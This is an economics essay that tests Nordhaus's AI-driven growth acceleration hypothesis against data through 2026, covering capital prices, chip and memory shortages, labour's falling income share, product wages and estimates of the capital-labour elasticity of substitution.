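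The combined price of information equipment and software was 7% lower in the third quarter of 2025 than in 2017, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a fall of about 4% a year relative to other output. The price barely changed in the last year of that period. Conventional capital shows no sign of becoming cheap. The bureau's price index for other equipment, such as farm and construction machinery, rose by 28% in the five years to the third quarter of 2025 (DBnomics, *Other equipment*).

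The price of capital as a whole is therefore not falling faster and faster. Computer prices nearly stopped falling between 2012 and 2020, which is particularly hard to reconcile with the theory. Demand for AI hardware cannot explain this slowdown because it came before the AI boom. Inadequate adjustment for quality might explain part of it, but correcting the computer price data would not make conventional capital any cheaper.

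### The ratio and the mix of capital since 2012

The capital-output ratio has not risen sharply either. Nachtrieb (2026), in *Equations of Motion for an Economy*, used the bureau's figures to track output per unit of capital, the inverse of this ratio, in 17 sectors from 1998 to 2023. Output per unit of capital was flat or falling in 13 of them, so the capital-output ratio was flat or rising there. Almost all the growth in output per worker, 1.9% a year, came from more capital per worker.

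This looks more favourable to Nordhaus's prediction than his own results up to 2012, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Nachtrieb leaves real estate out of the main calculations, and stating capital in constant 2020 dollars may not fully adjust it for quality. A slowly rising ratio is also common in ordinary growth, when firms give each worker more equipment.

In Nachtrieb's model, AI could instead lower the capital-output ratio by making new capital more productive per dollar. Output per unit of capital would then start to curve upwards. Nachtrieb leaves open whether AI will do this. The paper estimates that there has been no such improvement since the Second World War, and that an improvement of 1% a year from 2027 would raise growth from 1.5% to 2.4% by 2050. But its historical estimates are too imprecise to rule out an improvement of that size. Even in manufacturing,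 one of the best-measured sectors, the 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 5.2% a year. Since the models differ on whether the unadjusted ratio should rise or fall, a modest movement either way is weak evidence about acceleration.

Capital has continued to shift towards information. In its July 2026 update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that software and research were still taking a growing share of private nonresidential capital, and it classed this as strong evidence of transformation. However, the lab compares recent values with a trend held flat from 2010, so an old trend can get that rating just by continuing. The lab also found that information processing equipment had recovered from a long decline, but only to the share of all business equipment it had in the early 2000s.

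Investment data suggest that the mix of capital is now changing faster. Businesses spent $1.38 trillion on information equipment and software in 2025, 16% more than the year before, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment*. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that real investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Investment in software grew by 9.6% and in research by 7.5%, while housing investment fell.

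A surge in investment can greatly speed up the growth of a stock of short-lived capital. If a firm has 100 computers, scraps 25 a year and buys 30, its stock grows by 5%. If it buys 65% more, or about 50, the stock grows by 25%. Computer purchases across the United States rose by about 65% in real terms in the year to the first quarter of 2026, so the real ratio of computers to output is probably rising much faster than it did in 2000–2012. If computers are 1% of the capital stock, a 20% rise in their ratio to output raises the overall capital-output ratio by only 0.2%.

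### Shortages of memory and AI chips

Memory prices rose far more than computer prices in 2025 and 2026. Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reports that contract prices for conventional DRAM, the working memory in computers, rose 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025. The research firm TrendForce expected another 55–60% in the following quarter. Together, the two increases would more than double the price in six months. Manufacturers had moved production towards memory for AI servers, leaving less for other uses. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives a forecast of a further 10–15% rise in the last quarter of 2026.

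AI chips have become more expensive as well. The price of one of Nvidia's workstation chips rose from about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 to $16,000, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that between January and autumn 2026, rents rose by 160% for the H200 chip, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the older H100 (cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*). Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. These comparisons follow the same chip over time, so better hardware cannot explain the increases.

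The exact size of the increases is uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions but $3.53 in advertised rates. Another reason for caution is that Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies. But prices have clearly risen, and the shortage has reached ordinary buyers. Counterpoint Research's *US inflation numbers show impact of memory shortage on PC prices* found that American consumer prices for computers were rising year on year for only the second time in 15 years, the first being at the height of the pandemic.

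#### Demand outrunning supply

Spending on computers rose by 73.3% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The quantity bought, as measured in the Bureau's *Real gross private domestic investment* series, rose by 65.4%. Dividing 1.733 by 1.654 gives a price rise of just under 5%. A large rise in quantity together with a rise in price means that demand grew faster than supply. If computers had become more expensive only because they were harder to make, firms would have bought fewer of them.

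Higher costs also contributed. Marketplace's *Import prices are up for AI components, construction materials, and more* (2026) reports that import prices in September were 8% higher than a year earlier, and economists it interviewed blamed both war-related oil costs and AI investment. Tariffs of up to 50% on steel, aluminium and copper have also raised construction costs. Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, said that data-centre builders accept higher prices as long as their projects stay on schedule. Builders of homes and unrelated factories are cutting back, which raises information capital's share of new investment even if machines get no cheaper.

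Rising prices also make spending a poor measure of how much capital companies buy. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that capital spending by the largest cloud companies will grow by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, while memory's share of it rises from 47% to 68%. On those figures, spending on everything except memory would fall by nearly a tenth in 2027. A test that measures information capital in dollars would show rapid growth even if the companies installed fewer processors.

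#### What the shortage means for the theory

A temporary memory shortage is consistent with computing getting cheaper in the long run. But in Nordhaus's model, the economy can turn any of its output into information capital at once, while memory manufacturers need years to build a new factory. The shortage is therefore evidence of a bottleneck inside the information sector, and a reason to expect any acceleration to be slower than the model implies.

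How long DRAM prices stay high will be more informative. TrendForce expects price increases to slow to 0–5% a quarter in the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), so it does not predict a fall even then. If prices stayed high for years after new factories opened, a shortage would no longer be a good explanation.

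Higher rents for old chips could fit the theory. In Nordhaus's equations, progress makes existing machines more productive as well as new ones, so the income from each machine rises, while the price of the work it does should fall. Suppose the rent on an H100 rises by 35% in a year, but better AI software lets it do three times as much useful work. The cost of that work would fall by 55%, but a hardware index would show only the 35% increase in rent.

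A simple shortage would also raise rents, so we can't settle the matter from rents alone. Settling it would require a price index for a fixed amount of AI work, such as answering a certain set of questions to a certain standard, and even that index would need constant updating as people moved on to harder tasks.

### Can a small sector matter?

Computers were only 0.5% of private capital in 2012, but that understates their importance, because they have to earn more per dollar invested than longer-lasting capital. To use invented figures, a building may have to earn 7 cents a year for each dollar invested, 5 to satisfy investors and 2 to cover wear. A computer that wears out at 30% a year, while new ones get 15% cheaper, has to earn about 50 cents, including the same 5 for investors. If all other capital earned 7 cents, computers would earn about 3.5% of capital's income. If capital as a whole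 earns a third of national income, computers would earn a little over 1% of national income.

Computers are a tiny part of the capital stock, but if their quantity grew by 25% a year, they would add about 0.3 percentage points to annual output growth. This is a substantial contribution in an economy growing at 2%. A small sector can therefore help to produce a boom like that of the late 1990s, but it cannot bring growth anywhere near 20% until its share of income is much larger.

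Information's share of spending grows at a rate that depends on how fast its relative price falls and on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Nordhaus shows that the ratio of spending on information to spending on everything else grows at about (σ − 1) times the rate of that price decline. With σ = 1.25 and a fall of 10% a year, a sector with 2.0% of spending reaches 2.6% after a decade. He notes that this is almost exactly what happened to information processing equipment after 2000.

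At that pace, information capital would take nearly 90 years to grow from a tenth of the capital stock to half. If its relative price falls by only 4% a year, as the relative price of equipment and software has since 2017, this would take about 220 years. With σ = 2 and a price fall of 10% a year, it would take 22 years.

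## Capital's share of income and real wages

Capital's share of income should climb towards 100% if machines easily replace workers, and this test favours acceleration more than any other. Nordhaus measured the share as all income other than labour compensation. In American data up to 2015, it rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year from 1990 and by nearly 0.5 points a year from 2000, so he counted the test as positive.

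In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year once capital's share is near 80%. If the share rises by 0.47 percentage points a year from about 40%, it reaches that level around 2100, give or take 20 years depending on the sample period. Nordhaus called this projection primitive. He thought the measured rise was probably an upper bound, and that economists did not understand its causes well enough to link it to capital becoming more productive.

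The trend may also be slightly weaker than he reports. His regressions include a small negative trend for the whole period since 1948. If the actual slope since 2000 is the sum of that trend and the one he reports, capital's share has risen since then by 0.45 percentage points a year in the whole economy and 0.32 in nonfarm business.

### Labour's share since 1947

In the third quarter of 2026, workers in American nonfarm businesses received 53.0% of output as compensation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The non-labor share was 47.0%.

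The fall has been uneven. In an earlier release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share at 65.8% at the start of 1947 and 62.8% at the end of 2000, a drop of only three points in more than half a century. *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, an annual series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, covers the years since then. Its figures are a few points higher than those in the quarterly series, but they show the timing clearly. Labour's share fell from 68.1% in 2001 to 61.2% in 2010, was still 61.2% in 2019, and fell to 58.3% by 2024. About 70% of the decline since 2001 had happened by 2010, long before generative AI.

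The latest fall is partly a matter of prices. Jared Bernstein, writing as econjared in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, explains the arithmetic, which is approximately

growth of labour's share = growth of hourly compensation − growth of output prices − growth of output per hour

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, this comes to 4.5 − 4.1 − 2.1 = −1.7%. On a share of about 54%, that is a fall of 0.9 percentage points. Roughly 75% of the fall came in the second quarter, when output prices rose at an annual rate of 7.0%. In *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, Roytburg (2026) says oil drove the inflation of that spring and summer. Higher oil prices raise the revenue of American oil producers without raising their payrolls much, so they probably explain part of the fall.

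Early estimates are also unreliable. Roytburg cites the first published share for the second quarter, 52.8%, but the bureau later revised it to about 53.4%.

### Redoing the extrapolation

The table below repeats Nordhaus's exercise with the quarterly data. Each projection is a straight line through capital's share in the third quarter of the starting year and in the third quarter of 2026, extended until the share reaches 80%. The figures up to 2000 come from the bureau's earlier release, and the later ones are percentages converted from an index, FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*.

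| Starting year | Labour's share in that year | Annual rise in capital's share (points) | Year capital's share reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 65.9% | 0.16 | 2229 |
| 1990 | 62.6% | 0.27 | 2150 |
| 2000 | 63.4% | 0.40 | 2109 |
| 2014 | 55.2% | 0.18 | 2209 |
| 2019 | 56.0% | 0.42 | 2105 |
| 2025 | 53.9% | 0.86 | 2065 |

With 2000 as the starting year, the projected date is close to Nordhaus's, and eleven years of new data have hardly changed it. But the dates in the table span more than 160 years, and even a small change in the starting point can move them a lot. In FRED's figures, labour's share rose by about a point between the third quarter of 2014 and the second quarter of 2015. Starting from the later quarter instead of the earlier one brings the 80% mark forward from 2209 to about 2140.

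In the model, if effective capital per worker grows at a constant rate, so does the ratio of capital income to labour income, which means that capital's share doesn't rise in quite a straight line. The ratio rose from 0.58 in 2000 to 0.89 in 2026, or about 1.7% a year, and at that pace capital's share would reach 80% around 2118. The projected date therefore depends much less on the shape of the curve than on the choice of starting year.

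A more serious problem is that the 80% threshold indicates acceleration only if capital's share is rising because machines are replacing workers. The share could reach 80% without any acceleration if companies gain more power to set prices or owners report their pay differently.

### Problems of measurement

#### Housing and depreciation

In *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015), Matthew Rognlie studied capital's share of income in large rich economies after subtracting depreciation. This net share fell until the 1970s and then rose again. Its overall increase since 1948 came entirely from housing. In the rest of the economy, the fall and later rise roughly cancelled out.

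Housing is a good objection to Nordhaus's figures for the whole economy, since higher house prices are not evidence about information technology. The objection is much weaker against the 53.0% figure, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics excludes owner-occupied homes from business output.

Higher depreciation can lower labour's share of gross output without changing its share of net output, which is what remains after depreciation. Suppose firms produce 100 units, pay workers 60 and lose 10 to wear and tear. Labour gets 60% of gross output and two thirds of the 90 units of net output. If firms switch to equipment that wears out faster and depreciation rises to 15, workers who still get two thirds of net output receive 56.7 units, so their gross share falls by more than three points. The Heritage Foundation's *Labor’s Share of Income Little Changed Since 1948*, an older analysis by a conservative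 think tank, makes this kind of argument. It found that labour had consistently received about two thirds of nonfarm businesses' net income, except around the technology boom of the late 1990s.

This matters for who benefits from growth, but it isn't evidence against acceleration. Nordhaus's growth equation uses capital's gross share, and depreciation would rise in an economy that accumulated more and more short-lived computers.

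#### Owners who work in their own businesses

Self-employed people earn a mixture of pay and profit, and statisticians have to guess how to divide it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that they earn the same per hour as employees in the same sector. In *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013), Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found that about a third of the decline in the published labor share was an artefact of this method.

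A related problem arises when owners who incorporate take part of their pay as profit to save tax. A doctor who owns a practice and makes $400,000 a year might take half as salary and half as profit. The statistics then count $200,000 as capital income, although the doctor earned it by working. Bernstein says that Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share since 2000 to owners reclassifying their pay, mostly in professional services, finance and health care.

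These two fractions cover different periods and different groups of owners, so they shouldn't be added together. But the second alone changes the extrapolation a lot. If a third of the fall in the nonfarm business share since 2000 came from reclassified pay, excluding that third would move the date in the table from 2109 to about 2160.

#### Software and research

National accountants used to treat a company's spending on software and research as a running cost, like electricity. They now treat it as investment, which raises measured output. Suppose output is 100 and wages are 62 under the old method. Counting 5 of research spending as investment raises output to 105. Wages stay the same and the extra 5 counts as capital income, so labour's share falls from 62% to 59%.

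Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng (2020) found in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* that this change explains the entire decline in the American labour share. Under the old treatment, the share has no downward trend.

The decline still reflects a real change. The new treatment lowers labour's share by a growing amount only because software and research have become a larger part of the economy, as Nordhaus's theory predicts. But assigning all the resulting income to capital is doubtful. For example, when programmers accept lower pay in return for shares in the company, part of what looks like a return on software is a return on their work.

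### Offshoring, cheap machines and market power

The remaining explanations assume the fall is real. Elsby and his co-authors considered offshoring the leading candidate, because labour's share fell most in the industries most exposed to imports. If a company moves its labour-intensive work to another country, the work that remains at home uses more capital per worker, and labour's share falls without any new technology.

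Offshoring cannot easily explain why labour's share has fallen in so many countries at once. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found a worldwide decline of about five percentage points between 1975 and 2012, and attributed roughly half of it to cheaper investment goods. They estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, at 1.25, so capital's share of income rose as firms bought more machines at lower prices. This is Nordhaus's mechanism. Karabarbounis finds in a later paper that labour's share has continued to fall in the United States and elsewhere, according to the abstract quoted in *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay* (Jayakumar, 2026).

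Labour's share of income was flat for most of the 2010s and fell after 2019. Falling machine prices are a poor explanation for this most recent fall, because computer prices barely declined between 2012 and 2020 and have risen since, and conventional equipment has become more expensive.

Market power works differently. If companies charge more than it costs them to produce an extra unit, labour's share becomes

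labour's share = (1 − α) / μ

where α is now the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%, and μ is the price divided by that extra cost. With perfect competition μ is 1, and capital's share of income equals α, as Nordhaus assumed. If α is a third and stays there, raising μ from 1.05 to 1.26 lowers labour's share from 63% to 53%. That would account for the whole decline since 2000 with no change in technology, although it would be a very large increase in market power.

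David Autor and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, found that labour's share declined largely because sales moved towards a few highly productive companies that spend little of their revenue on labour. The decline was greatest in industries where sales became most concentrated. Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent (2021) found that labour's overall share fell in American manufacturing while its share at the typical plant rose. If cheap machines were replacing workers everywhere, labour's share should have fallen at the typical plant too.

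The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for nonfinancial corporations show where the income has gone recently:

| Per unit of output | Change, 2017 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Price | +29% |
| Labour cost | +23% |
| Depreciation, interest, taxes on production and similar costs | +22% |
| Profit before tax | +69% |

Labour costs, depreciation and other non-labour costs all rose more slowly than prices, and only profit took a larger share of revenue. If companies had been replacing workers with computers that wear out quickly, depreciation should have grown relative to output. The evidence is imperfect because the table combines depreciation with interest and taxes, and because profit includes the ordinary return on shareholder-financed capital. Still, Simcha Barkai reached a similar result for earlier decades in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020), estimating that what American corporations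 had to pay for the use of their capital had fallen as a share of income along with labour's share, while pure profit had risen.

Several of these explanations are compatible with an acceleration driven by AI:

| Explanation for labour's falling share | Would an AI-driven acceleration also produce it? |
|---|---|
| Dearer housing | No |
| Faster depreciation | Yes, because computers and AI chips wear out or go out of date quickly |
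| Owners reporting pay as profit | No |
| Software and research counted as investment | Yes, because both would grow relative to output |
| Offshoring | No |
| Cheaper investment goods | Yes, if σ is above 1 |
| Market power and superstar firms | Possibly, as a side effect, but it can happen without any acceleration |

### How much of the fall is due to AI?

AI can hardly have caused most of the decline in labour's share, because most of it came before ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022. In the annual data, the share fell by 2.9 points between 2019 and 2024, and 2.3 points of that fall had occurred by 2022.

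*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by economists at the New York Fed, examines whether the recent fall in labour's share is unusual. It finds that the share rose at the start of the pandemic, then declined and flattened out, much as it did around recessions before 2000. It also splits the change in the payroll share, which excludes benefits, into changes within 14 broad sectors and shifts of activity between them. Essentially all of the decline in 2019–2024 happened within sectors, as it did in 1999–2004 and 2007–2012. The growth of industries where wages are a small share of income, such as software, therefore cannot explain the decline, but superstar firms, automation and reclassified pay remain possible explanations.

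Gregory Daco, chief economist at EY-Parthenon, takes a similar view of the timing. He told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the falling share came from a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and restraint in hiring. He thinks AI has so far mainly concentrated profits in fewer companies. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, gives AI a somewhat larger role. It suggests that AI investment may be directing productivity gains towards owners, and notes that software investment grew by 11.1% a year between 2019 and 2024, faster than any other type of investment. But the fact that investment rose while labour's share fell doesn't show that one caused the other.

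Evidence from individual firms looks more favourable to workers. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, found in European data that adopting AI raised firms' labour productivity by 4%. The gain came from more capital per worker. Employment did not fall, and workers at these firms earned higher wages. Labour's share could still have declined if wages rose by less than 4%.

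Wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI as a substitute for labour, with conventional capital as a separate input. In this model, more AI lowers labour's share if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour, σ, is above 1. It lowers wages only if σ is also above 1 divided by conventional capital's share of income. Conventional capital earns about 26% of income in the baseline, so the threshold for lower wages is about 3.8. If σ is between 1 and about 3.8, total income grows enough to raise wages even though labour's share falls.

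In the model's baseline, 10% more AI capital lowers labour's share of income by about 1%, or half a percentage point. But this assumes that AI capital already earns 20.6% of all income. If it earned 2% instead, with σ unchanged, the same increase would lower labour's share by only about 0.05 points. AI capital would then have to grow enormously to produce a fall of the size seen since 2019.

### Which price index to use

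The wage test depends on how one adjusts wages for inflation. Suppose a bakery sells bread at $2 a loaf and pays a baker $20 an hour, the price of ten loaves. If the price of bread and her pay both rise by 10%, her hourly pay still equals the price of ten loaves, so the bakery has no new reason to replace her with a machine. But if her rent has risen by 20%, she is worse off.

The *product wage* is pay divided by the price of what businesses produce, and it determines whether hiring someone is profitable for a firm. Dividing pay by consumer prices gives the purchasing power of wages. The wage formula in Nordhaus's model refers to product wages, and he measured those. Real hourly compensation, the figure usually reported in the news, uses consumer prices.

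Product wages and the purchasing power of hourly compensation can diverge for years. Between 2017 and the third quarter of 2026, the price of nonfarm business output rose by 33% and consumer prices rose by 37%, so product wages grew by 14% and purchasing power by 11%. Over the last year of that period, output prices rose faster than consumer prices, so product wages grew by only about 0.4% while purchasing power grew by 1.0%.

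An acceleration driven by cheap machines should raise product wages faster than workers' purchasing power. Product wages are measured against the price of business output, which includes investment goods, such as computers, that households buy little of. If those goods became very cheap, product wages could rise sharply while the cost of rent and groceries kept purchasing power from rising nearly as fast.

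### The wage test

If growth is accelerating in the way Nordhaus describes, wages should be accelerating too. He found that they were not, and in the 2017 revision he moved the figures to an appendix. The last row of this table brings them up to date with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' data for nonfarm businesses:

| Annual growth of product wages | Private or nonfarm business | Total economy |
|---|---|---|
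| 1960–1990 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 1990–2000 | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 2000–2013 | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 2017 to third quarter of 2026 | 1.5% | – |

Product wages have grown no faster in recent years than in 2000–2013, and much more slowly than in the 1990s, so the theory still fails this test. Real hourly compensation does not support the theory either, having grown by 0.1% in 2023, 2.2% in 2024 and 1.4% in 2025.

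These averages include benefits and the pay of top earners, so they may overstate how well most workers have done. Bernstein recommends looking at median pay as well, and quotes the journalist Greg Ip, who reports that hourly wages have risen 3% after inflation since the end of 2019, while profits have risen 50%.

### Which model fits the data?

The slow growth of wages and the rise in capital's share are the same finding, because a fall in labour's share means by definition that product wages have grown more slowly than productivity. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose by 21.9% between 2017 and the third quarter of 2026, while product wages rose by 14.3%. Dividing 1.143 by 1.219 gives 0.94, which matches the fall in labour's share to 94% of its 2017 level.

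#### Nordhaus's model

In Nordhaus's model, product wages grow at 1/σ times the growth rate of output per worker. Since 2017, product wages have grown by 1.5% a year and output per hour by 2.2%. The ratio is about 0.68, which implies that σ is about 1.5. This is above 1, as the theory requires, and not far from the 1.25 in his simulation.

But the same calculation for single years implies very different values of σ: about 1.05 for 2024, 1.3 for 2025 and nearly 5 for the year to the third quarter of 2026. How easily machines can replace workers cannot change that much in two years. Oil prices, profit margins and the business cycle must be moving the ratio, and they may well be affecting the nine-year average too.

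The capital-output ratio is a better check, because in Nordhaus's model a given rise in capital's share requires a specific rise in that ratio. Between 2000 and 2012, capital's share rose from 32.3% to 38.7% in the annual data, a factor of 1.2. The quality-adjusted capital-output ratio should therefore have risen by about 150% if σ = 1.25, or by 44% if σ = 2. In Nordhaus's data, it fell by about 2%.

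Poor measurement of quality is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The figures can be reconciled at σ = 1.25 only if statisticians missed improvements of nearly 8% a year in *all* capital, including offices, warehouses and roads owned by businesses. Even at σ = 2, they would have had to miss improvements of about 3% a year.

The recent data therefore match Nordhaus's model in the direction of capital's share but not in its cause. Market power fits both facts more simply. If productivity grows by 2.2% a year and the ratio of prices to costs (μ) rises by 0.7% a year, product wages grow by 1.5% a year and capital's measured share rises, even if the capital-output ratio doesn't change. Over the nine years since 2017, μ would have to rise from, say, 1.20 to 1.28.

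Nordhaus's mechanism may still be operating, with information capital replacing labour on a small scale and larger changes in profits, trade and accounting hiding the effect. If this substitution grew, its effect on wages should become clearer. With σ = 1.25 and productivity growth of 5% a year, product wages would grow by 4% a year, faster than in any period in the table, even as labour's share continued to fall. A falling share combined with fast-rising product wages would be much better evidence for his theory than a falling share alone.

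#### Models in which wages fall

Average wages are still rising, but in Korinek and Suh's scenarios where wages collapse, the collapse can follow a long rise. Slow but positive wage growth therefore does not show whether an economy is heading for a collapse.

Falling wages are likely to appear in data on occupations and regions exposed to automation long before they appear in national figures. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarises a study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that compared areas of the United States with more and less exposure to industrial robots. One additional robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42% and the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points. Such displacement can do real harm in the places it affects while national averages keep rising.

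## Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour

Growth in Nordhaus's model accelerates only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is above 1. Wages and productivity since 2017 imply a σ of about 1.5, but only if cheaper machines caused the whole fall in labour's share. Economists have estimated σ more directly for decades, without agreeing. Kenneth Arrow and three co-authors mostly found values below 1 in 1961, and Ernst Berndt got about 1.2 in 1976. In a 2008 survey, Robert Chirinko concluded that σ was below 1, most likely between 0.4 and 0.6. Nordhaus reviewed these and later studies, ran his own regressions and called the result ambiguous, with σ somewhere near 1.

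### Why one country's history is not enough

When wages rise relative to the cost of using machines, firms use more capital per worker, but new technology also changes how much capital they want. With a constant σ, the two effects add up as follows:

growth of K/L = σ × growth of w/r + (1 − σ) × growth of A_L/A_K

Here K/L is capital per worker, w is the wage and r is the cost of using a unit of capital for a year. A_L is the amount of work that each unit of labour does, and A_K is the amount that each unit of capital does. Technical change is biased when A_L and A_K grow at different rates.

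Suppose wages rise by 20% relative to the cost of capital, and capital per worker rises by 25%. If workers and machines became more efficient at the same rate, σ is about 1.2. If workers' efficiency instead grew by 30% relative to that of machines, σ is 0.5. Nordhaus's acceleration is possible in the first case but not in the second.

Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and a co-author proved in 1978 that σ cannot be identified from time series on output, inputs and the value that each input adds, however long the series. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, explain that economists need a change in wages or capital costs that is unrelated to the bias of technology, or else they have to assume something about that bias.

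Nordhaus's regressions show how much depends on that assumption. He used data on American nonfarm businesses to estimate how the ratio of capital income to labour income changes as capital per worker rises. He did this first without any bias in technology, then with a bias that grows at a steady rate:

| Period | σ with no bias | σ with a steady bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–2014 | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| 1948–1965 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
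| 1965–2014 | 1.19 | 0.83 |

The estimates above 1 all assume that workers and machines improve at the same rate, whereas in Nordhaus's model only machines improve. The column with a bias is therefore more relevant to his theory, and all its values are below 1, but they are imprecise. When Nordhaus allowed for disturbances that persist from one year to the next, the 0.66 became 0.75 with a standard error of 0.13, which is not clearly different from 1. In both columns σ is higher after 1965, and he sees no reason why it should stay constant.

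Felipe and McCombie (2020), in *The Illusions of Calculating Total Factor Productivity and Testing Growth Models*, make the more radical objection that a regression of output on capital and labour may fit almost perfectly and still provide no information about technology. This is because output equals wages plus profits by definition in the national accounts. If the shares of wages and profits are constant, simple algebra turns this identity into the production function with σ = 1, whatever technology firms use. If the shares vary, the identity can take other forms, including a production function with a different constant σ.

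This objection is a good reason to distrust production functions fitted to national accounts. It is weaker against studies of how firms respond when wages rise for an unrelated reason, because the identity holds however many machines the firms buy.

### Countries and factories

Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated their σ of 1.25 by comparing countries. Labour's share fell more in countries where the price of investment goods fell faster, as it should if σ is above 1. Andrew Glover and Jacob Short argued in 2020 that biases in the method made this estimate too high, and that capital accumulation cannot explain the worldwide fall in labour's share.

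Estimates of σ that compare wages between countries can be wrong if workers are more efficient in some countries than in others. Suppose workers in one country are twice as efficient as workers in another, and each has twice as much capital. Output per worker and wages are then both twice as high, whatever σ is. An economist who assumed that workers were equally efficient would infer that σ was exactly 1. If the true value is 0.5, such differences in efficiency push the estimate up.

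Oberfield and Raval compared factories within the United States instead. They used the Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants every five years, for 1987 to 2007. Plants in the same industry pay different wages depending on where they are, but pay much the same for machinery. If σ is 0.4, plants where wages are 10% higher use about 4% more capital per worker. Their plant-level estimates of σ were roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

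Local wages might be high because local workers or technologies are unusual, so Oberfield and Raval also made estimates using only the wage differences they could trace to other causes. These causes included the growth of local industries outside manufacturing, and climate, since people accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant. The resulting estimates ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6. Oberfield and Raval also compared plants within the same firm, because such plants should face similar borrowing costs, and got estimates of 0.55 to 0.65.

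The σ of a whole industry can be much higher than that of its plants. The economist Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that even if every plant uses capital and labour in fixed proportions, σ can be 1 for the economy. When wages rise, plants with few workers gain a cost advantage and take customers from plants with many. In a simple version of Oberfield and Raval's model,

industry σ = (1 − χ) × plant σ + χ × ε

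where ε measures how readily customers switch between plants when prices change. The index χ measures how much plants differ in their use of capital. It is 0 if all plants use the same mix, and 1 if some use only machines and the rest only people. In American manufacturing it averaged about 0.1. With a plant σ of 0.4 and an invented ε of 3, the industry σ is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.66.

Oberfield and Raval used the actual figures and a fuller model that includes materials. They estimated that σ for American manufacturing is 0.5–0.7 and has declined slightly since 1970. About a third of the substitution comes from customers switching between plants. If firms also develop new technologies in response to higher wages, σ is higher but still below 1.

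This is the strongest single piece of evidence on σ in this literature because it requires no assumption about how technology changed over time. But it covers only manufacturing in one country. An earlier draft, Oberfield and Raval (2014), estimated the American σ at about 0.7, the figure Nordhaus cites, and found a substantially higher σ in less-developed countries.

### Combining thousands of estimates

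Two meta-analyses combine the published estimates. In *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) used 2,419 estimates from 77 studies to put the long-run σ for the American economy between 0.45 and 0.87. In most industries, σ did not differ significantly from its value for the economy as a whole.

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collects 3,186 estimates from 121 studies covering many countries. The average is 0.9 when each study gets the same weight, which would support Nordhaus's conclusion. But Gechert and colleagues argue that much of this average comes from publication bias.

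Suppose the true σ is 0.5 and noisy studies produce estimates anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5. Researchers who get a negative number know something is wrong and try another method. Those who get 1.5 have no such warning, although their estimate is as far from the truth as −0.5. If journals publish only the positive estimates, the published average is too high, and the noisiest studies exaggerate the most.

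The published estimates fit this pattern. Less precise estimates are higher on average, and positive estimates are about six times as likely to appear as negative ones. Thirty estimates fall just above the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only nine fall just below it. Gechert and colleagues used the link between precision and size to calculate the estimate that a perfectly precise study would give, and got about 0.5. Other corrections for the bias gave about 0.3 to 0.6.

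The choice of method also matters:

| Choice of method | Typical effect on the estimated σ |
|---|---|
| Estimating σ from wages and leaving out the cost of capital | +0.28 |
| Replacing the production function with a linear approximation | +0.24 |
| Comparing industries instead of countries or states | −0.19 |
| Expressing inputs and output relative to a common base point | −0.28 |
| Measuring only the short-run response | −0.38 |

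The linear approximations usually start from σ = 1, so they tend to produce estimates close to 1. Leaving out the cost of capital can also push estimates towards 1, because efficient workers earn high wages and produce a lot whatever σ is.

After correcting for publication bias and favouring the methods they consider best, Gechert and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.6. Other economists might choose different methods. Even with comparisons between countries, which Gechert and colleagues think inflate the estimates, the elasticity is 0.5 and the upper end of the interval is 0.81.

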